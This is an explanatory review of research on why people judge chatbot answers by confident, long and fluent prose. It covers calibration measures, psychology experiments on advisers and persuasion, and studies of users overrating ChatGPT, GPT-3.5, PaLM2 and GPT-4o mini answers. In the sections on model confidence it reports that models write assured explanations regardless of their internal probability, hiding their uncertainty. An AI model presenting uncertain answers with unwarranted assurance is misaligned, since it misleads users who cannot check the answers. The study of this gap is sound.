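# Fluent, confident and lengthy prose as a cue of expertise in chatbot answers

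## How is the gap between perceived and actual accuracy measured?

Millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about health, science, law and the news. A person who asks a question usually does not know the answer, and so has little knowledge to check the reply against. Readers instead tend to take polished, long and confident writing as a sign of expertise, but the large language model behind a chatbot can write this way whether or not the answer is right. A reader's estimate of an answer's accuracy can therefore differ from its actual accuracy, and researchers who study this gap have to measure both.

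*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reprints a ChatGPT-4o answer to the question of whether all people are born with fingerprints. The answer opens with a yes, followed by the weeks of pregnancy in which prints form (the 10th to the 16th), a line on the joint influence of genes and environment, the fact that even identical twins have different prints, and a conclusion that begins with "Therefore". The answer is wrong, because people with adermatoglyphia, a rare genetic disorder, have smooth fingertips from birth.

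A reader who has never heard of adermatoglyphia has almost no way to tell from the text that the fingerprint answer is wrong. The grammar is clean, no word signals doubt, and the detail about weeks is the kind a specialist would add. Only outside knowledge or a search would expose the error. Other wrong answers contain errors that a reader can find without either. One in the same set states that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations it gives, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half.

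Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend the wrong answer because they needed wrong answers for an experiment, so the example is not evidence of how often such errors occur. They do report that the replies were similar in nature to those ChatGPT gave when asked only the question. Chatbots also make errors of this kind without being asked to. In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, years and universities, and none gave the right title or year.

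A language model learns from an enormous body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. After "tuna", to use an example from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), likely words include "sandwich" and "salad". The program picks a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Spelling, grammar and the general shape of an expert's paragraph follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, so a model that predicts well gets them right. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues use this contrast between spelling and birthdays to show where errors come from. They also warn against blaming the word-by-word procedure, since people produce one word at a time too. In their analysis, errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever the procedure. Good prose often accompanies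 a correct answer but does not guarantee one.

### Perceived accuracy, trust and reliance

Studies of how people respond to such answers measure three different things, and the literature has often run them together.

Perceived accuracy is a person's estimate of the probability that a chatbot's answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured it directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed each participant 40 questions, each with a model's answer and supporting text, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. They call the result "human confidence".

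Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. The usual definition, published in 2004 by the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, including a widely used one with 12 items. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer, and studies usually record it as giving the same answer as the chatbot. When the answer is a number, such as a price estimate, they can instead record how far a person moves from their first guess towards the chatbot's advice.

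How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), point to two experiments that set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations raised "trust". The other surveyed people about an admissions algorithm and found that explanations made no difference. These results may not conflict, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second an attitude. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) notes that people can also rely on a system without trusting it. For example, someone with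 no other source may follow advice they doubt.

Trust in a chatbot should match its accuracy, so too much and too little trust are both errors. If a chatbot improves from 60% right to 90% right, its users should trust it more. A finding that people trust polished answers more is therefore weak evidence of misplaced trust unless the researchers also show that polished answers are not right more often, or hold accuracy fixed while they vary the polish.

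Reliance can similarly go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is following wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work through 48 tasks with ChatGPT. When its first reply was right, participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases, so there was hardly any underreliance. When its first reply was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13. The sample is tiny, and Kim and colleagues offer the counts only as context, but the contrast shows why a study needs both right and wrong answers. If all the answers were right, a participant who agreed with everything would appear to make no mistakes.

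Agreement is also a weak measure because the person may have held the same view before seeing the advice, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. In 20 of the experiments, people therefore answer first, see the advice, and can then revise their answer. This lets researchers count how often people who began wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who began right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. The design suits chatbots less well than, say, a radiologist's diagnostic aid, since people often turn to a chatbot because they have no first answer to give.

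A deeper problem with the usual definition of overreliance is that it can include sensible decisions. If an adviser is right 80% of the time and a reader can't tell which replies are wrong, the reader does best to follow the advice every time. Each wrong answer the reader follows still counts as overreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show that the definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person follows the AI too little. Yet most of the loss in the same experiments comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

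They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and measure how often the person defers to the AI. They compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the person's shortfall in performance into two parts. One comes from deferring too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from deferring on the wrong occasions. The distinction matters in multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time, although the models were right on only about half the questions. More scepticism across the board would probably have lowered participants' scores, because they lacked the knowledge to do better. When they departed from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

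### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings of perceived accuracy allow a finer comparison than counts of agreement. Researchers compare the ratings with a key of correct answers.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a reader is well calibrated, then about 70% of the answers they rate at 0.7 are right. The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

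$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This measure sorts the N answers into M bands by confidence. For each band B, it takes the distance between the average confidence, conf(B), and the share of right answers, acc(B). It then averages the distances, weighting each band by its number of answers. A score of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every band.

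Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The measure here is the AUC (area under the curve), which is easiest to understand as a chance: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how likely it is that the right one got the higher rating. With C for confidence, i running over the right answers and j over the wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr)$$

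The function I is 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the term for ties. That term matters when people use only a few round numbers, because without it a reader who gave every answer the same rating would score 0 instead of 0.5.

Now suppose a reader rates 100 answers and uses only two ratings, 0.9 and 0.6.

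| Rating | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Distance from rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22, so the ratings are off by 22 percentage points on average. Every error here is an overestimate, but ECE measures only the size of errors, so it would be the same for a reader who underestimated accuracy by the same amounts.

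The AUC compares each of the 56 right answers with each of the 44 wrong ones, which makes 56 × 44 = 2,464 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 36 × 20 = 720 of them. The ratings are equal in 36 × 24 + 20 × 20 = 1,264 pairs, which count half, as 632. That gives an AUC of 1,352 / 2,464, or about 0.55, so this reader can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the reader then hears that chatbots make mistakes and lowers every rating by 0.2, so the 0.9s become 0.7 and the 0.6s become 0.4. Each band is now 0.10 away from its share of right answers, and the ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The AUC stays at 0.55 because subtracting the same amount from every rating doesn't change their order. The reader now has a better idea of how accurate the chatbot is overall, but still can't tell any better which answers to doubt. Even perfect calibration wouldn't help with that, since replacing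 the original ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.6 and 0.5 would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUC at 0.55.

A reader can also discriminate perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Someone who gave 0.9 to all 56 right answers and 0.6 to all 44 wrong ones would have an AUC of 1 but an ECE of 0.32, worse than at the start of the example. Readers need calibration to decide whether to consult a chatbot at all, and discrimination to decide which of its answers to look up.

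Actual accuracy depends on the questions researchers choose. Steyvers and colleagues chose trivia questions that covered the whole range from easy to hard for the model, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of them right, against 85% of the larger pool. Someone who had learned from experience to expect 85% would look badly overconfident on the selected set without having misjudged the model in general. Comparisons between two styles of answer on the same questions are still valid, but an ECE value alone does not generalize well to other questions. Forty ratings per person were also too few to fill the confidence bands, so the team computed ECE for each group as a whole, where one person's overconfidence can offset another's doubt. They could compute AUC person by person.

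### Model confidence

Researchers can also measure model confidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. For each multiple-choice question, Steyvers and colleagues collected the five most likely next tokens and their probabilities from GPT-3.5, made by OpenAI, and PaLM2, made by Google. They kept the entries for the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the letters had probabilities of 0.28, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.07, the total would be 0.80, so the model's answer would be C, with a confidence of 0.40/0.80, or 0.50.

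Open questions have no fixed set of answers, and the probability of a particular sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. For these questions, Steyvers and colleagues used a method from earlier work. They had GPT-4o answer, showed it the question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, though Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that this is less accurate than using the probabilities.

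Model confidence is an imperfect but informative guide to accuracy. Its AUC was about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.15. These figures apply only to those older models and the question sets used, but the method works for any model whose developer lets outsiders see the probabilities.

Chatbot users usually see an answer and its explanation, but not the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which programmers can request. In an illustration from Steyvers and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to option C, a reader puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, and the correct option is A. The researchers obtained explanations by giving the model its chosen answer and asking it to explain that answer, without using the probabilities. The resulting text argues for C much as it would have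 if the probability had been 0.96. Readers therefore have to judge the answer from the prose, and people given ordinary explanations generally rated the models as more accurate than they were. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between how closely the reader's confidence and the model's confidence match actual accuracy the calibration gap. They call the difference between how well the two distinguish right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. Where the discrimination gap is wide, the model's probabilities separate good answers from bad ones to some degree, but the wording does not convey that difference to readers.

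## Why do people judge competence by how an answer is written?

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by something other than its content. Psychologists studied what people use instead long before chatbots existed, mostly with financial advisers, persuasive messages and student essays. Many of their findings concern a confident tone, a lot of supporting text and easy-to-read sentences, all of which stand out in a chatbot's reply.

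### Sure advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of a series of stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme adviser was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. They also thought that adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls.

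The two advisers were right about the same 18 of 24 stocks. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points, for example putting the chance of a rise at 80% when the moderate adviser put it at 65%. Even so, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

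The students may have had a better reason than it seems. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moderate adviser always gave 75% for the predicted direction and the extreme adviser always gave 90%. On the 18 stocks that went as predicted, the extreme adviser was off by 10 points and the moderate adviser by 25. On the other six, the extreme adviser was off by 90 points and the moderate adviser by 75. The extreme adviser was closer on most stocks and had the smaller average miss, 30 points against 37.5. The moderate adviser does better only on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, such as the average squared error (0.19 against 0.21). Someone who watched the stocks one at a time could easily have concluded that the extreme adviser was more accurate.

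Lazy thinking doesn't obviously explain the preference either. In the third experiment, students with a higher "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, seemed to like the extreme adviser more. The more recent *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also found that advisers who make several forecasts can look more expert by being less sure on average, as long as their confidence varies more from one forecast to the next. Enjoying thought and thinking reflectively may be different traits, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they leave it unclear who is most swayed by a confident tone.

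### Longer messages

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo explain shortcuts of this kind in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. In their theory, people who are both motivated and able to weigh arguments take the "central route". People who lack either motivation or ability take the "peripheral route" and form a view from a simple cue, such as who is speaking. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to an exam. A student who knows the material works out each answer, while one who doesn't may reason about tests in general and try "b" because "c" has already come up twice.

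In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments in a message works as a cue. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, students read a case for a new graduation exam that would begin either the next year or ten years later. The case contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. Students with little at stake responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. For students with a lot at stake, extra strong arguments made the message more persuasive, and extra weak ones made it less persuasive.

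Other experiments don't all agree. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found almost the reverse. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Students who expected to discuss something else were unaffected by the number of arguments and responded to how likable the writer was. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a later experiment with three or nine arguments, found no significant main effect. One difficulty is that an extra argument is also extra content, so a reader who gives it weight may be reasoning well.

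Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, avoided that difficulty by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the number of words. They first asked 120 students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate argued against preservation. He gave three strong or three weak arguments, each about 160 words in the long version and about half that in the short one. The long version had more detail but essentially the same information, and readers in a pretest rated the two as similar in strength.

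Students who had listed little were persuaded more by long messages than by short ones. On a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more opposition to preservation, they averaged 4.92 after the long message with strong arguments and 3.59 after the short one. With weak arguments, the averages were 5.86 and 4.21. Length made little difference to students who had listed a lot (4.01 against 3.95 for strong arguments, and 2.93 against 2.76 for weak ones), but they found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones. The pattern fits the theory, though the evidence is modest. The effect of length was statistically significant among the less informed students, but the overall test of whether length mattered more to them than to the others was not, and each average comes from only 8 to 14 people.

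The students also rated how expert the speaker was, and across the whole sample he seemed more expert when he used more words. The averages suggest that this came mainly from the best-informed students. When his arguments were weak, they rated his expertise 9.13 out of 15 in the long version and 6.30 in the short one, while the least informed students rated it 8.29 and 8.36. This difference between the groups was also not significant and may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in the data that knowledge stops people from seeing a wordy speaker as more expert, even where it stops them from adopting his view.

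Experts judging work in their own field can make the same error. In a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues substantially lengthened reviews of submitted papers without adding information. Participants who rated the lengthened reviews gave them higher scores for quality than other participants gave the originals (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023).

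Judges' own knowledge made a clearer difference in a 2024 experiment by Alexander Bower and colleagues, *How Experts and Novices Judge Other People's Knowledgeability from Language Use*. One group answered general knowledge questions and described pictures on subjects such as basketball or cartoons. A second group read pairs of descriptions and decided which writer knew more. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw one description from each writer, compared with 50% for guessing. Less knowledgeable judges went by the number of specific statements, whether true or false. More knowledgeable judges marked writers down for false specific statements. A less knowledgeable judge would credit ChatGPT's fingerprint answer for naming the 10th to the 16th week of pregnancy even if those weeks were wrong.

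### Text that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take something in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed that it can affect whether people believe a statement. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen, and varied only the colour of the letters. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the others true at chance level.

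The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is, so it is a cue with no validity. Its effect is also small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to take in, has a larger effect. A 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues put it at 0.49.

Complicated language can make a worse impression on readers. In a poll reported in Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, Oppenheimer took personal statements from graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), readers gave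 the originals an average of 0.67 and the versions with long words −2.1. A version with a third of the words replaced fell in between.

Clumsy synonyms could explain that result, so Oppenheimer also tested simplified text. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, he chose the one with the most long words and replaced them with shorter ones. Readers rated the writer of the simplified version as more intelligent (4.80 out of 7 against 4.26). In another experiment, students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and half of them knew who had written it. Students who read the simpler translation rated the writer as more intelligent, whether they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6) or not (4.7 against 4.0). Knowing his name raised the ratings by at least 1.6 points, more than the simpler wording did.

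Ease of reading seems to explain at least part of why people judge competence by how an answer is written. Students rated an author as less intelligent when the page was in a hard-to-read italic font than when it was in an easier one (4.04 against 4.50). But they rated the author as more intelligent when the page had obviously been printed with low toner than when it was printed normally (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer's explanation is that people who notice an irrelevant cause of their difficulty overcorrect for it.

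The statistics are weaker than the agreement between these experiments suggests. Oppenheimer reports the first result as significant at the 5% level, but his test value (an F of 2.46 with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The font result reaches significance only on a one-sided test. The readers were Stanford students, who could understand the long words and, as Oppenheimer points out, may have been unusually willing to work through them. Still, the experiments show fairly consistently that needless long words did not help a writer. If these results carry over to chatbots, a plain and orderly answer should gain more from its style than an ornate one.

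### When readers see the errors

Confidence can also hurt an adviser's credibility if the adviser turns out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) gave people invented eyewitness testimony, then revealed that a witness had made an error. According to Sah and colleagues, the error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did less harm to a less confident one. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people care more about a witness's calibration than about confidence alone.

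This seems to contradict Price and Stone, whose students could see how the stocks had done and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues looked for what determines which result occurs. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After a first guess, each person saw a fictional adviser's estimate and how confident the adviser was in it, and could then revise their guess. Confident advisers were about 95% sure and cautious ones about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants saw the true weight after each one.

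Accuracy then affected credibility more than confidence did. On a 5-point credibility scale, confident advisers scored higher than cautious ones when both were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67), but lower when both were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

In a second experiment, with 377 people, one group learned for free whether the adviser had been right, another could give up a lottery ticket to find out, and a third never learned. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as how far a person moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two, so 1 means adopting the advice completely.

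| Information on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Only the differences in the second and third rows were statistically significant. People with no information on accuracy followed confident advisers almost completely, regardless of whether the advice was right.

The participants who could pay for information are the closest match to chatbot users, who can usually look an answer up but have to spend time on it. Only 44% of these participants ever bought any. On average, they bought information 0.63 times out of a possible five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was cautious. The confident tone therefore made people more likely to follow the advice and less likely to find out that it was wrong. Those who never paid moved 0.83 of the way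 towards a confident adviser and 0.42 towards a cautious one. Among those who did pay, confidence made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.68), but people chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People do not necessarily dislike hearing about uncertainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, with 11 studies and 4,806 participants who forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who expressed doubt about themselves by saying they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to choose the uncertain one. They seemed to readily accept uncertainty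 about the event itself, as when an adviser says with assurance that there is a 70% chance of rain.

### Is it a mistake to use such cues?

A reader who trusts a confident or detailed answer isn't necessarily making an error. That depends on cue validity, which is how well a feature of an answer predicts that the answer is right. To measure it, compare how common the feature is among right answers with how common it is among wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two:

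$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{assured})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{assured})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{assured}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{assured}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a source is right half the time. If assured prose is three times as common among its right answers as among its wrong ones, the odds that an assured answer is right are 3 to 1, or 75%. If assured prose is equally common among both, the chance stays at 50%. A reader who learned from the first kind of source and judges the second kind the same way will overestimate the chance that each assured answer is right by 25 percentage points.

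The reader also loses the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the first source gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones are assured. A reader who rates assured answers at 75% and hesitant ones at 33% is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70. At the second source, 60 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones are assured. The same ratings are now 25 points too high for assured answers and 17 points too low for hesitant ones, and their AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. The size of the error depends on how accurate the source is. If both sources were right 80% of the time, a reader calibrated to the first would rate an assured answer from the second at 92%, 12 points too high.

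The strongest argument for relying on these cues is that they often work when the adviser is a person. Sah and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where advisers stated their own confidence, the more confident advisers were often more accurate, so people who followed them may have been acting rationally. But the link is frequently weak, and some studies found none. Bower's judges did better than chance from one short description. Length can also be informative. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate it with strength because, in their experience, strong cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments.

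People sometimes misread these cues even when the writer is human. Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study by James Pennebaker and Laura King in which students who used more long words in class assignments also had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Readers in his own experiments rated writers lower for using long words. The findings are compatible because he inserted needless long words, whereas the students chose their own. But a reader who took every long word as a bad sign would tend to underrate students like those in the 1999 study.

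The ratio is probably lower for a chatbot than for a person. Someone who knows nothing about embryology will struggle to write a convincing paragraph on how fingerprints form, and someone who bluffs risks losing credibility when others find out. A language model can write an equally convincing paragraph whether or not it has the facts right. A sure tone, length and polish also tend to appear together in its answers. If each had a ratio of 3 and they were independent, a reader who thought an answer 50% likely to be right could justifiably raise that to 96% after seeing all three. If all three appear in nearly every answer, right or wrong, the reader would have little reason to change that estimate. Measurements are needed to find out how far the ratio falls in practice and whether length still predicts correctness in model answers.

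One defence of the heuristic is that people start with a reasonable assumption and correct it when they learn more. Tenney and colleagues make roughly this claim with their "presumption of calibration", which holds that people assume an informant is well calibrated until they have evidence to the contrary. Sah and colleagues found that people's ratings only partly fit this presumption. Participants rated a confident adviser's credibility at 3.54 when they didn't know the adviser's record and 4.41 when they knew the adviser had been right. But they followed the advice about as closely in both cases (0.89 and 0.84).

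People also have trouble correcting the assumption that confident advisers are more likely to be right, because confidence discourages them from checking. Checking the advisers who sound unsure makes sense if the assumption holds, but if it doesn't, readers skip the checks that would reveal this and keep believing it.

People can learn to interpret a cue differently if they get feedback. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to associate ease of reading with false statements, the reverse of the usual link between ease and truth. Participants learned this more easily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. Chatbot users could in principle learn in the same way how much to trust a polished answer, but only if they regularly found out which answers were wrong.

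## How far do people overrate chatbot answers, and does polish hide errors?

In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated ordinary answers from two of three language models as far more accurate than they were. The 122 participants were native English speakers in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a recruitment site for research. Two groups saw questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test covering high-school to professional level, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. Another group saw trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-4o mini.

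Each person rated how likely 40 of these answers were to be right. One explanation is about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. It starts with the answer (the carts end up with the same velocity), cites conservation of momentum and repeats the answer after "Therefore".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 39 | 42 |
| Model accuracy on the questions used | 55% | 50% | 63% |
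| Model accuracy on the larger pool | 63% | 51% | 85% |
| ECE of participants' ratings | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| AUC of participants' ratings | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| AUC of model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

Steyvers and colleagues also report an "overconfidence error" which, unlike the ECE, includes only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy. It multiplies the gap in each band by the confidence in that band. Because confidence is never above 1, this error can't be larger than the part of the ECE that comes from overestimates. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.220 and the ECE was 0.264, so overestimates account for at least 0.220 of the ECE and underestimates for at most 0.044. Participants therefore rated GPT-3.5's answers 18 to 26 percentage points too high on average. The same calculation gives 17 to 29 points for PaLM2 and 0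 to 17 for GPT-4o mini.

### How much of this is due to the choice of questions?

Steyvers and colleagues chose both the multiple-choice and the trivia questions to range from easy to hard for the models. They do not report telling participants how often the models were right.

A participant who expected GPT-4o mini to get its usual 85% would have rated its answers 22 points too high. That is more than participants' average error, so the choice of questions could explain all of it. The same reasoning could explain part of the overestimate for GPT-3.5 (8 points) and almost none of it for PaLM2 (1 point). But participants had probably never seen either model's exam results. If they based their expectations on easier everyday questions, even the overestimate for PaLM2 may have been a reasonable guess that was wrong for this test.

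Participants' AUC was much lower than that of model confidence. Misjudging overall accuracy can't explain this gap, because shifting every rating up or down by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. The choice of questions also affects the AUC, but only moderately for model confidence, which had an AUC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini on the larger pools of questions.

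Participants had little relevant knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which online workers without specialist knowledge got 35% of similar multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The low AUC is therefore better evidence that the explanations gave readers little help in spotting wrong answers than that the readers were careless.

All three models are several generations old. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4o mini in 2024, and Google released PaLM2 in 2023. If people gave a more accurate model the same ratings, the overestimate would shrink and could turn into an underestimate, but the AUC would not necessarily improve.

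The experiment shows how large the gap was but doesn't show that polish caused it. All the explanations were fluent, so there were no clumsily written ones to compare them with.

### Convincing answers with errors in them

Programmers can test an answer by running the code, so they are a useful group for studying whether good writing hides errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each reply with the accepted human answer and with documentation, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. Few of the code errors were superficial, with only 2% in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, and 48% in logic.

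They then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, up to eight of these questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and the human one in the same font and format. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. In later interviews, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's insightful explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions led them to believe a wrong answer.

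Polish did not outweigh correctness overall. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, participants rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 out of 5 against 3.21) and preferred them 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but this is less bad than it sounds because 63% of all the ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong. The percentages are approximate. Participants rated 56 pairs of answers, and the 35% of cases in which they preferred ChatGPT would be 19.5 pairs.

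ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in several ways. In the full set, they were longer on average (266 tokens against 214). In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's wording scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential language, while human answers more often contained phrases such as "I guess". The interviews suggest that style played a part, but people don't always know what persuaded them.

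*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that compared ChatGPT's explanations with other kinds of help. In it, 80 online workers judged whether claims were true or false. The claims, half of them true, came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia that are meant to fool others. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation. The mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote these after receiving ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

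The other groups saw the Wikipedia passages alone, the passages with ChatGPT's explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. The table gives the share of correct judgments, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
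|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation from ChatGPT did worse than people with no help, but they were not simply copying it. There were only two possible verdicts, so anyone who judged a claim wrongly when ChatGPT was wrong agreed with it. When ChatGPT was wrong, people's judgments matched its verdict 51% of the time without help and 65% with its explanations, a rise of 14 points. When it was right, agreement rose 26 points, from 61% to 87%. Wrong explanations were about half as persuasive as right ones.

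Relying on the explanations was also a fairly good strategy. Participants who saw them judged 74% of claims correctly overall, against 59% for those with no help, and someone who always followed ChatGPT would have got 78% right. People with the Wikipedia passages did about as well (73%), but took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one minute.

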